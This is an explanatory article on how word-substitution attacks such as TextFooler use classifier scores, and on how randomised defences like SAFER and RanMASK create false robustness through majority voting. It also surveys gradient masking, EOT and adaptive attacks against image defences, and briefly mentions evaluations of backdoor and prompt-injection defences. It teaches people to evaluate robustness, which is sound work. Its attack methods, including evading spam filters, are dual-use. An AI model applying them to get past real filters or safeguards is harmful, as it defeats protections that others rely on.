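# False robustness in text classifiers: how random sampling and majority voting hide the scores that word-substitution attacks follow

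## How word-level attacks use a model's scores

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A score can be the network's raw output (a logit) or a probability that the program computes from the logits.

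A word-level attack is a search that replaces words with near-synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer, although a person would still put the text in its original class. Someone might run one to get a message past a spam filter. Researchers run them to find out how far a classifier can be trusted, and they judge a proposed defence largely by how often the attacks fail against it.

That way of judging can mislead, because some defences add randomness to the input or let many runs of a model vote on the answer, and both can disturb the scores that guide the search. The attack then fails more often and the classifier looks more robust, even where texts that fool it still exist. Such a gain is called false robustness, and it disappears when the attacker adapts the attack to the defence. How it arises depends on how the attack uses the scores.

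### Why the search needs scores

An attacker with unlimited computing time could try every permitted rewording and would not need scores. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words with T substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has about 1.4 × 10^34.

Attackers therefore search only a small part of this space, and they need the model's score to judge whether a change that has not flipped the label has brought the text closer to flipping. In the notation of Yoo and colleagues, the attacker tries to raise 1 − F_y(x′), where x′ is the altered text and F_y(x′) is the probability that the model gives to the true class y. In a score-based attack, the attacker reads this number after each query, meaning each text submitted to the model, and does not need to know the network's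 weights or design.

### A greedy attack on one review

The best-known attack of this type is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* as a baseline for later work. It is greedy, meaning it makes the best change it can find at one position, then moves to the next without revisiting earlier ones. The review and scores in the following example are invented.

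The classifier labels the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the ending is lovely" positive with a score of 0.94. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far that score falls.

| Word deleted | Score for "positive" | Fall from 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| lovely | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| ending | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| acting | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| plot | 0.93 | 0.01 |
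| drags | 0.98 | −0.04 |

Word importance ranking orders words by how much deleting each one changes the model's scores. The attack also deletes words such as "the" and "but", but then removes them from the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar. If a deletion alone changes the label, the formula adds the rise in the new class's score, which moves that word higher in the ranking.

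TextFooler then works down the list. For each word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, using a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to measure the change in meaning. The classifier then scores the text with each remaining candidate in place of the original word.

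Suppose three candidates remain for "superb". "Terrific" gives a score of 0.95, "splendid" 0.88 and "grand" 0.69. None flips the label, so the attack keeps "grand", which lowers the score most. A replacement for "lovely" must now bring the score below 0.69. "Beautiful" (0.70), "charming" (0.73) and "delightful" (0.78) don't, so the attack leaves "lovely" unchanged and goes on to "ending", where "finish" gives 0.62, "conclusion" 0.58 and "finale" 0.46. With two classes, 0.46 for positive means 0.54 for negative, so the label flips and the attack stops with "The plot drags, but the acting is grand and the finale is lovely."

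The search took 23 queries (one for the original, 13 for the deletions and nine for the candidates) and changed two of the 13 words. If several candidates for the same word had flipped the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest in meaning to the original. It would have reported failure if it had reached the end of the list without flipping the label.

The attack used the scores both to rank the words and to compare the synonyms for each word. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, describes these two steps as typical of score-based attacks. It also points out that the attacker gives up on a word when no synonym lowers the score. In TextFooler's published algorithm, if no candidate flips the label, the best one must score strictly below the current text to be accepted.

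The method works very well against undefended models. Jin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify short film reviews from the MR dataset, then attacked it. The attack reduced its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using an average of 166 queries per review. On the much longer reviews in the IMDB dataset, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with an average of 1,134 queries per review.

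Ranking the words seems to matter less than the first evidence suggested. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random without changing the rest of the attack, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller difference on MR when they took substitutes from HowNet, a lexical database. Their attack fooled BERT on 48.8% of the texts with a random order and 53.6% with ranking by deletion. The difference was probably smaller because their random search could continue through the whole text, whereas Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed. Ranking made more of a difference on the long reviews of the Yelp dataset, where the attack fooled BERT on 91.9% of the texts with ranking and 72.3% with a random order.

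### How PWWS and BAE differ

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, does the two steps in the opposite order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and first find, for every word of the original text, the synonym that lowers the true class's probability most. Only then do they rank the positions. Each word gets the value

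H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

where ΔP_i is the fall that the best synonym causes and S_i is the fall when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place. The softmax function turns the S values into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack makes the swaps in descending order of H until the label changes.

PWWS as published does not check that each swap lowers the score as it makes it. If a classifier's scores never moved, PWWS would keep replacing words with arbitrary synonyms in an arbitrary order. Ren and colleagues tested a baseline very close to this, and their results show roughly how much each use of the scores contributes. Random synonyms lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 45.36%. Choosing the synonyms by score but taking the words in reading order lowered it to 10.00%, about 35 points further. Full PWWS, which also uses scores to rank the words,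 lowered it to 5.50%, only 4.5 points further. The ranking mainly reduced the share of words replaced, from 15.06% to 3.81%.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, but then masks the chosen word and uses pretrained BERT to propose words that fit the gap. This gives more natural sentences than a list of synonyms, but a word can fit the gap and reverse the meaning, as "bad" does when it replaces "good" in "the food was good", so a similarity filter has to remove such proposals. BAE can also insert a word beside the chosen one. Against a BERT classifier on MR, replacement alone reduced accuracy to 44.05%, and replacement followed by insertion reduced it to 19.21%.

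The filters are imperfect, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer in some of the attacks' successes. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked people to judge the sentiment of original and attacked texts. The judges matched the true label on 90 to 96% of the originals, depending on the dataset, but on only 79 to 85% of the texts that TextFooler and BAE had altered.

### Draws, averages and votes

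In all these examples the classifier runs once per query. A randomised defence instead runs a single model, the base classifier, on many randomly altered copies of the input, for instance with some words hidden or replaced by synonyms. Each run is called a draw. There are two common ways to combine the draws into one answer. Score averaging takes the mean score for each class across the draws and returns the class with the highest mean. A majority vote counts how many draws produced each class and returns the class with the highest count.

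The table shows five invented draws for one review.

| Draw | Score for "positive" | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | positive |
| 2 | 0.58 | positive |
| 3 | 0.55 | positive |
| 4 | 0.52 | positive |
| 5 | 0.10 | negative |
| Combined | mean 0.47, so negative | 4 to 1, so positive |

Here the two rules disagree because one draw with an extreme score outweighs four moderate ones in the mean but counts as only one vote. The attacker also sees a mean score of 0.47 under averaging, whereas the natural score under voting is the share of votes, 0.8. A synonym that moved the first draw from 0.60 to 0.55 would lower the mean to 0.46 but leave the share of votes at 0.8.

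Real defences use more draws. Li and colleagues took 100 for each text in AG's News, a set of news items in four topics, and 16 for each IMDB review. They averaged logits rather than probabilities. Because the copies are random, the same text can get a slightly different score on a second query.

### What the measurements mean

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the classifier get wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right, and an attack makes it misclassify 720 of those. Accuracy under attack is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, and the attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The number of queries is the average number of texts that the attack submits to the classifier per input. Li and colleagues consider a higher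 number better for the defence because the attack then takes more work.

These figures depend on the attack and the limits placed on it. Jin and colleagues report 12.5% accuracy for BERT under TextFooler on AG's News, and Li and colleagues report 19.1% for the same pairing. The benchmark let the attacker change at most 30% of the words and make at most 50 queries per word of text, and it set its own threshold for similarity of meaning. Comparing a defence from one paper with a baseline from another can therefore mislead by several percentage points, even if the defence hides no scores.

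Even if every laboratory used the same settings, accuracy under attack could still overstate robustness. A classifier is truly robust on an input if it gives the right class for every text that the attacker's rules permit, but an attack tries only some of those texts. Finding one that the classifier gets wrong proves that the input is not robust, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Every truly robust input survives the attack, but some survivors may not be robust, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of inputs that are truly robust. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) state the same rule for image classifiers in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* and add that a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

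The bound assumes that the permitted texts keep their class. The human judgements that Garg and Ramakrishnan collected show that this assumption sometimes fails. When it does, the measured accuracy can be too low for a reason unrelated to the search.

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods on the same model, texts and permitted edits, and their results show how loose the bound can be. With BERT on MR and HowNet substitutes, a greedy search with ranking by deletion succeeded on 53.6% of the texts. A greedy search that skips the ranking and tries every position again after each change reached 78.6%. Beam search, which keeps the eight best partial rewordings at each step instead of one, reached 81.2%. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and steers them towards the best found so far, reached 82.4%.

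The number of queries per successful attack rose too, from 59 for the ranked search to 2,039 for the particle swarm. An evaluator who ran only the ranked search would have concluded that BERT withstood 46.4% of the attacks, when the true share was at most 17.6%. This BERT had no defence, so the whole gap came from the search. The gap was much smaller with a narrower choice of synonyms, where the ranked search succeeded 17.0% of the time and the particle swarm 21.8%.

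Running several attacks helps, provided the evaluator combines them input by input. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for testing models, argues against the common practice of quoting only the most successful attack's result. Suppose ten attacks each fool a classifier on a different tenth of the test set. Accuracy is 90% under each attack alone, but 0% if an input counts as robust only when all ten attacks fail on it. A combined figure is still an upper bound, since an untried attack might succeed where the others failed.

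In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it, and computing the worst case exactly is usually infeasible.

### Two reasons for a failed attack

An attack can fail because no input allowed by its rules fools the classifier, or because such an input exists and the attack did not find it. The test result looks the same in both cases. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that, for attacks in general, one attack's failure does not guarantee that a stronger attack would also fail.

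The film review shows how a defence can produce the second case. Suppose two classifiers both label the original positive at 0.94. The first labels every permitted rewording correctly. The second still returns "negative" for the version with both "grand" and "finale", but neither swap flips the label by itself, and its reported score stays at 0.94 until the label changes. TextFooler tries "grand" and puts "superb" back because the score hasn't fallen. Later it tries "finale" and puts "ending" back for the same reason, so it never submits the two new words together. Unless some other single swap flips the label, TextFooler reports failure, and the second classifier appears as robust as the first.

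Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The name comes from work on images, where attacks follow the gradient of the model's error instead of its scores. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack's failure under masking does not mean that fewer changes would fool the model.

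## The gradient-masking critique and the tests it produced

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem before those working on text. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. These rates of change make up the gradient. In the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original if necessary, and repeats. A "white-box" attacker has the network's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

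### Nine methods from one conference

By 2018, researchers routinely tested their defences with attacks like PGD, and several defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, without changing the images more than the original papers allowed.

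Three of the broken defences used randomness. One resized each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the altered image fooled the classifier in all ten runs.

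Another defence transformed the image before classifying it, for example by dropping random pixels and filling the gaps, or replacing patches with ones from clean images. Its best versions had kept over 60% accuracy in the designers' tests, but the new attack reduced this to 0%. The remaining defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the network's neurons at random. Its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Repeated steps reduced its accuracy to 9% with a tight limit on pixel changes and to 0% with a limit about twice as loose.

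The two methods that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, which trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not bring either method below its claimed accuracy.

### How a gradient becomes useless

Shattered gradients arise when a step in the computation has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven masking methods, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Attackers can get around this by running the real defence forwards but substituting a smooth approximation for the non-differentiable step when calculating the gradient. Athalye and colleagues called this method backward pass differentiable approximation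 (BPDA). It reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

Often the approximation is to assume that the step leaves the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works against blurring and JPEG compression, which keep an image close to the original, but much less well against diffusion purifiers. These use an image-generating model to clean the input and considerably alter even unattacked images.

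Shattering can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes image classifiers that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Numerical rounding then made the gradient zero, and a different loss function solved the problem.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. An attacker calculates the gradient for one random setting, but the next run uses another.

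Gradients vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back into a network many times, because the overall derivative is then a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10^−15, while fifty factors of 2 multiply to about 10^15, and neither gives the attacker a usable direction. PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, had this property. Its reported accuracy was 46%, which BPDA reduced to 9%. An attacker can also avoid differentiating through the cleaning loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

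### Expectation over transformation

The remedy for stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT because altered images often stopped fooling a classifier when the camera angle changed. EOT finds changes that work on average across many angles. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages over the defence's random settings instead.

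Let r be one random setting and L_r(x) the loss on input x under that setting. The attacker wants to raise the average loss, E_r[L_r(x)], where E_r means the average over all settings. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, and a sample of n settings gives an estimate of it:

∇ₓ E_r[L_r(x)] = E_r[∇ₓ L_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) × [∇ₓ L_{r₁}(x) + … + ∇ₓ L_{rₙ}(x)]

The attack then runs as follows.

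1. Draw n random settings from the distribution that the defence uses.
2. Run the current image under each setting and calculate n gradients.
3. Take their mean.
4. Move the image a small step in that direction and pull it back within the permitted limit.
5. Draw new settings and repeat.

Suppose four draws give slopes of −0.9, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.9 for one pixel. The mean is 0.2, so brightening the pixel raises the loss on average, but an attacker who used only the first draw would darken it. The noise in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so quadrupling the draws halves the noise. Averaging ten draws per step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning.

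The attacker has to average over fresh random draws at every step. The paper that introduced the random-resizing defence tested it with an attack that averaged over a small fixed set of resizing patterns, so the attack worked only against those patterns. The paper had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a related mistake in the tests of Mixup Inference, a defence that blends the input with random other images and averages the logits. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting changes to the image, and the defended model kept roughly 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and averaged at each step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

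ME-Net is more similar to the text defences that hide random words, because it drops random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. BPDA with one random mask per step left 35% accuracy, and averaging over 40 masks per step left 15%. With adversarial training added, the same two attacks left 50% and 32%, while adversarial training alone gives over 40%. Part of ME-Net's robustness was real. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the underlying classifier without any random masking, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, so training on masked images had apparently made the network somewhat harder to fool.

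Averaging doesn't help an attacker who optimises for the wrong goal. One defence rejected any image whose logits shifted too much when it added noise, and its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. PGD with EOT rarely got past it, because PGD pushes the network towards abnormally high confidence, which the detector also picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. With EOT applied to that goal, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

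Randomness also makes it harder to define a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that got unaltered test images wrong in 5 to 10% of runs, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier got it wrong. Counting a single error as a successful attack would make such a defence look worse than it typically is, which is why the ten-out-of-ten rule in the 2018 tests is useful.

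### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking gradients rather than removing the inputs that fool the model.

- A one-step attack beats a repeated one. Repetition should only help, so the repeated attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the changes fails to reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker could turn the image into a picture of something else.
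- Random sampling within the limit finds images that fool the model where the gradient attack found none.
- A looser limit on the changes does not raise the success rate.

Some of the signs appeared in the papers that proposed the defences. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but 67% on images that fooled a separately trained model. An attack with no limit on how much it could change an image succeeded at most 30% of the time against Defense-GAN, which maps each image to the nearest one that a generative model can produce.

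The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence, particularly for randomised defences. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that the black-box attacks of the time, which relied on the model's confidence scores, performed poorly against models that were randomised or rounded their outputs. Noise can therefore make both white-box and black-box attacks fail, in which case comparing them does not show whether the defence is masking gradients.

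*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box method, and 76.63% under a white-box suite that uses EOT. It treats the lower white-box accuracy as a sign that the gradients are informative. But white-box accuracy could be lower even with a poor gradient if the defence's randomness also hindered Square Attack. In a further test, accuracy fell steadily as the limit on changes loosened. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce accuracy further.

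### Rules for an adaptive test

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues explain how to build one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, including the distribution of its random settings but not the particular draws. The attack should cover the whole defence, from input to final answer.

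A simple check recommended for randomised defences is to fix the randomness at one value and attack the resulting model. If the attack still fails and the designers believe that the model's robustness comes from randomness, the attack is probably faulty. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

They also recommend trying at least one attack that needs no gradient and one that sees only the predicted class, and checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate. The number of steps made a large difference when Tramèr and colleagues attacked one defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with each other. Its reported accuracy was 48%. A larger step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps instead of ten reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and then adding one of a different kind reduced it to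 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they got past all thirteen of the recent defences they took from leading conferences, almost all of which had already faced such an attack. They blame the designers' methods rather than a lack of tools, since designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required.

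EMPIR, one of the thirteen defenses, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precision. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which only approximates the vote but gave the attack a gradient to follow. Accuracy fell to 1.5%. The designers' own attack had left it at 13.5%, even though that attack allowed pixel changes about three times as large.

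Both groups warn against treating the rules as a checklist. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, and that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the second claim by asking language models to break published defences. Its best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. These results come from models of early 2025, and the success rate on real code was already too high to dismiss automation altogether.

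### How far recent papers follow the rules

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that researchers know the rules but do not always follow them. *Position* (2025), an essay on the state of the field, says that progress has been slow even against small changes to inputs, and that weak evaluations have often held it back. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences that adaptive attacks then break.

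Diffusion purifiers, which are randomised, are the best-documented recent case. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that early tests overestimated them and that two later groups, using stronger attacks, put their accuracy at about 46%. It adds that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests. Computing the exact gradient means storing a long chain of random cleaning steps, which takes a lot of memory, so earlier attackers used approximations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) avoids these approximations by computing the exact gradient in memory that doesn't grow with the number of steps, and then applies EOT.

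Majority voting does not seem to have made these purifiers robust. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that Kassis and colleagues found that tests using single runs and faulty gradients had overstated the purifiers' robustness, and that robustness also collapsed in versions with a majority vote.

Even a small amount of averaging can make a large difference. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. With random noise added to the page, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who did not know about the noise. It fell to 12.1% against an attacker who averaged over two noise draws per step and kept the most damaging of several altered versions. The test used only 60 pages, so the interval around the lower figure runs from 5% to 20%, but its upper end is still only about half the original estimate.

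Evaluations in neighbouring fields have similar problems. *SoK* (2025) reviews defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. It finds that few of the papers test against recent attacks, and that the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations of language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections still use attacks that are not adapted to the defence.

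Public leaderboards for image models excluded methods that were hard to evaluate, including randomised ones, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). This kept the rankings reliable but left the designers of randomised defences to check their own work. The tests themselves may also be unreliable, since *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers often assess new attack algorithms with flawed methods.

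### What carries over to text

TextFooler and similar attacks compare scores instead of calculating gradients. Their greedy search follows differences in score much as PGD follows slopes, so a defence that makes those differences zero, random or misleading has the same effect as a masked gradient. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing a text classifier's temperature can create false robustness without any randomness.

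Some forms of gradient masking matter less for text, because a step without a derivative does not hinder an attacker who never computes gradients. Tramèr and colleagues describe a network that rounds its logits very finely. Its gradients are zero or undefined, but an attacker can still tell which direction to change the input by comparing the outputs for two slightly different inputs. Rounding has to be coarse to stop a text attack, as it is in a majority vote over a few draws.

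Averaging over randomness carries over directly to text classifiers, since an attacker can submit the same text several times and take the mean score. This removes only random noise, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that if a defence shifts the scores in a consistent direction, averaging leaves the shift in place. Averaging also doesn't help against a majority vote if every draw chooses the same class by a wide margin.

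The attack on EMPIR suggests a way round the majority vote, but only for an attacker who can run the base classifier and read the score of each draw before the defence counts the votes. An attacker who sees only the final answer can't do this, so whether the vote hides the scores depends on what the tester lets the attacker know. Under the 2019 rules, a white-box tester should let the attacker know the whole defence.

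Errors are also harder to correct in text. PGD takes many small steps, so a few bad ones cancel out. A greedy word-level attack makes only a few large changes, so one misleading score can make it permanently miss the best synonym. Repeating queries reduces that risk. Li and colleagues count the extra queries in the defence's favour, whereas Athalye and colleagues maintain that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

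The warning signs need some adapting for text. Allowing more changed words or more synonyms should still raise an attack's success rate, and random replacements should not beat a guided search. But an attack restricted to synonyms has a finite set of texts to try, and a good classifier may get all of them right, so a success rate below 100% is suspicious only if the tester has lifted that restriction too. The usual word-level attacks are already black-box, so the nearest equivalent to comparing black-box and white-box attacks is comparing a label-only attack with a score-based one. An attacker who sees the scores can also work out the label, so if the label-only attack does better under the same limits, the scores are probably misleading the score-based attack.

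## SAFER and RanMASK: averaged scores against majority votes

SAFER and RanMASK, two randomised text classifiers, both combine their random draws by majority vote. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on each defence twice, once with the vote and once with averaged scores. SAFER's accuracy under attack was less than half as high with averaging as with the vote, although it classified unaltered texts equally well.

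### How SAFER makes a draw

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes each draw by replacing words at random with others from their "perturbation sets". Two words count as synonyms if their word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. A word's perturbation set contains the 100 closest words reachable through chains of synonyms, or all of them if there are fewer.

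To make a draw, the program replaces each word of the text with a random member of its set. Every member, including the original word, is equally likely, so a word with a full set has a 1 in 100 chance of staying unchanged. This reduces the effect of the attacker's substitutions. If an attacker has changed "superb" to "grand", the two words probably share many neighbours, so random copies of the altered text will look much like random copies of the original.

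SAFER returns the class c with the highest value of

g(X, c) = P(f(Z) = c)

where X is the text, Z is a random copy of it and f is the base classifier. Ye and colleagues call g a "soft score", but it is the share of draws that vote for the class.

They also train the base classifier on randomly altered texts, so that it learns to classify them. Larger perturbation sets obscure the attack more but damage the text. With a convolutional network on IMDB, accuracy on unattacked reviews was 88.5% with sets of 20 words, 88.1% with 100 and 67.5% with 1,000.

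### How RanMASK makes a draw

RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them with other words. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the published version, and Zeng, Zheng and colleagues posted a preprint under the same title in 2021. To make each copy of a text of h words at a masking rate ρ, the program keeps about (1 − ρ)h words, chosen at random. It replaces the rest with the marker used for hidden words in BERT's pretraining, so BERT already has some ability to fill the gaps. The base classifier, trained on texts masked at the same rate, labels each copy, and the class with the most votes wins.

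The masking rate greatly affects what the base classifier receives. A news item in AG's News has 44 words on average, of which each draw keeps about four at 90% masking and about 42 at 5%. If an attacker changes five words, no draw at 90% masking can contain all five, and 61% of draws contain none. At 5% masking, 78% of draws contain all five, so the base classifier usually reads nearly the text the attacker wrote.

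High masking rates suit news topic classification better than sentiment classification of short reviews. Several words usually point to a news item's topic, but a short review's sentiment may depend on one word, which heavy masking hides in most draws. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences with two classes, Zeng and colleagues got only 49.6% accuracy at 90% masking, no better than guessing. They used 30% masking for SST2. They also tried using a language model to choose the masked words, so that words likely to be out of place were hidden more often.

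Unlike SAFER, RanMASK does not require its designers to guess which synonyms an attacker will use, and masking can also hide deliberate misspellings. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same kind of random masking to models that rank documents. SAFER and RanMASK both provide certificates that depend on the share of votes.

### The benchmark comparison

The 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues covers eleven defences. For AG's News, they measured clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked texts) on the whole test set and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts. Every defence used BERT, and the randomised ones made 100 draws per query.

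For a text of average length, the benchmark's limits of 30% changed words and 50 queries per word allow 13 changed words and 2,200 queries. The attacker could try up to 50 synonyms for each word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder. Li and colleagues chose 50 because adding more synonyms hardly reduced undefended BERT's accuracy any further. They also gave SAFER a different set of synonyms from the attacker's, since a real defender would not know which ones an attacker uses.

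They averaged logits in their main tests, then repeated the attacks with a majority vote. The table gives the results under TextFooler.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, averaged scores | Under attack, majority vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 points |
| RanMASK, 5% masking | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 points |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 points |

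Undefended BERT had 94.5% accuracy on clean text and 19.1% under the same attack. The attack success rate against SAFER was 66.1% with averaging and 17.6% with voting. The paper also gives figures for a second attack, TextBugger, but several match the BERT-Attack results in its main table, so they are not reliable.

With averaging, 90% masking does best and 5% masking worst, whereas with voting, SAFER does best and 90% masking worst. The averaged result for 5% masking is only 2.4 points above undefended BERT, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 texts. One would expect little improvement from a defence that hides two words in 44, so a result of 68.6% would be remarkable.

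The choice between averaging and voting also changes which of the tested defences comes first. With averaging, the best result under TextFooler was 51.5%, from FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own form of adversarial training. FreeLB++ shifts BERT's word vectors during training in directions that raise the model's error, and it needs only one run per query. If they had used voting for the randomised defences, SAFER would have beaten FreeLB++ by 27 points.

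### How a vote flattens the scores

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to TextFooler's rule of replacing a word only if a synonym lowers the true class's score. When the random changes to the text have little effect on the base classifier, nearly all the draws receive the same label, and replacing one word rarely changes the vote count.

A simple model shows how this happens. Let a draw's margin be the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The draw votes correctly if its margin is above zero. Suppose the margins of the draws for one text follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ. The probability that a draw votes correctly is then

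P(correct vote) = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table follows an attacker who makes four edits, each of which lowers the average margin by about 0.5. The margins and spreads are invented.

| Average margin m | Correct votes out of 100, σ = 0.4 | Correct votes out of 100, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (original text) | 100 | 84 |
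| 1.5 | 100 | 77 |
| 1.0 | 99 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 60 |
| −0.1 | 40 | 48 |

The average margin falls at every step in both columns, so an attacker who sees averaged scores can tell that each edit helps. The votes also fall steadily when the spread is 2, but when it is 0.4, the first edit has no visible effect on them and the second removes about one vote.

TextFooler does even worse than the σ = 0.4 column suggests. After the first edit, there is a 99% chance that all 100 draws still vote correctly. In that case, TextFooler restores the original word, as in the film-review example, which returns the margin to 2.0 before it tries the next position. With averaged scores, it would keep all four edits and flip the label at the fourth.

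In this model, the voting classifier is no more robust than the averaging one. The bell curve is symmetrical, so most draws give the wrong label exactly when the average margin is below zero. Both versions therefore misclassify the same texts, and voting only makes those texts harder for an attack to find.

### Why the gap is small at 90% masking

At 5% masking, the draws for a text are almost identical, so their margins should be close together, as in the σ = 0.4 column. At 90% masking, each draw contains a few different words: one may include the name of a football club and another only "the", "on", "after" and "said". The margins vary widely, some draws vote for the wrong class even before the attack, and each harmful edit tends to change a few more votes. The score that TextFooler uses is therefore still largely visible.

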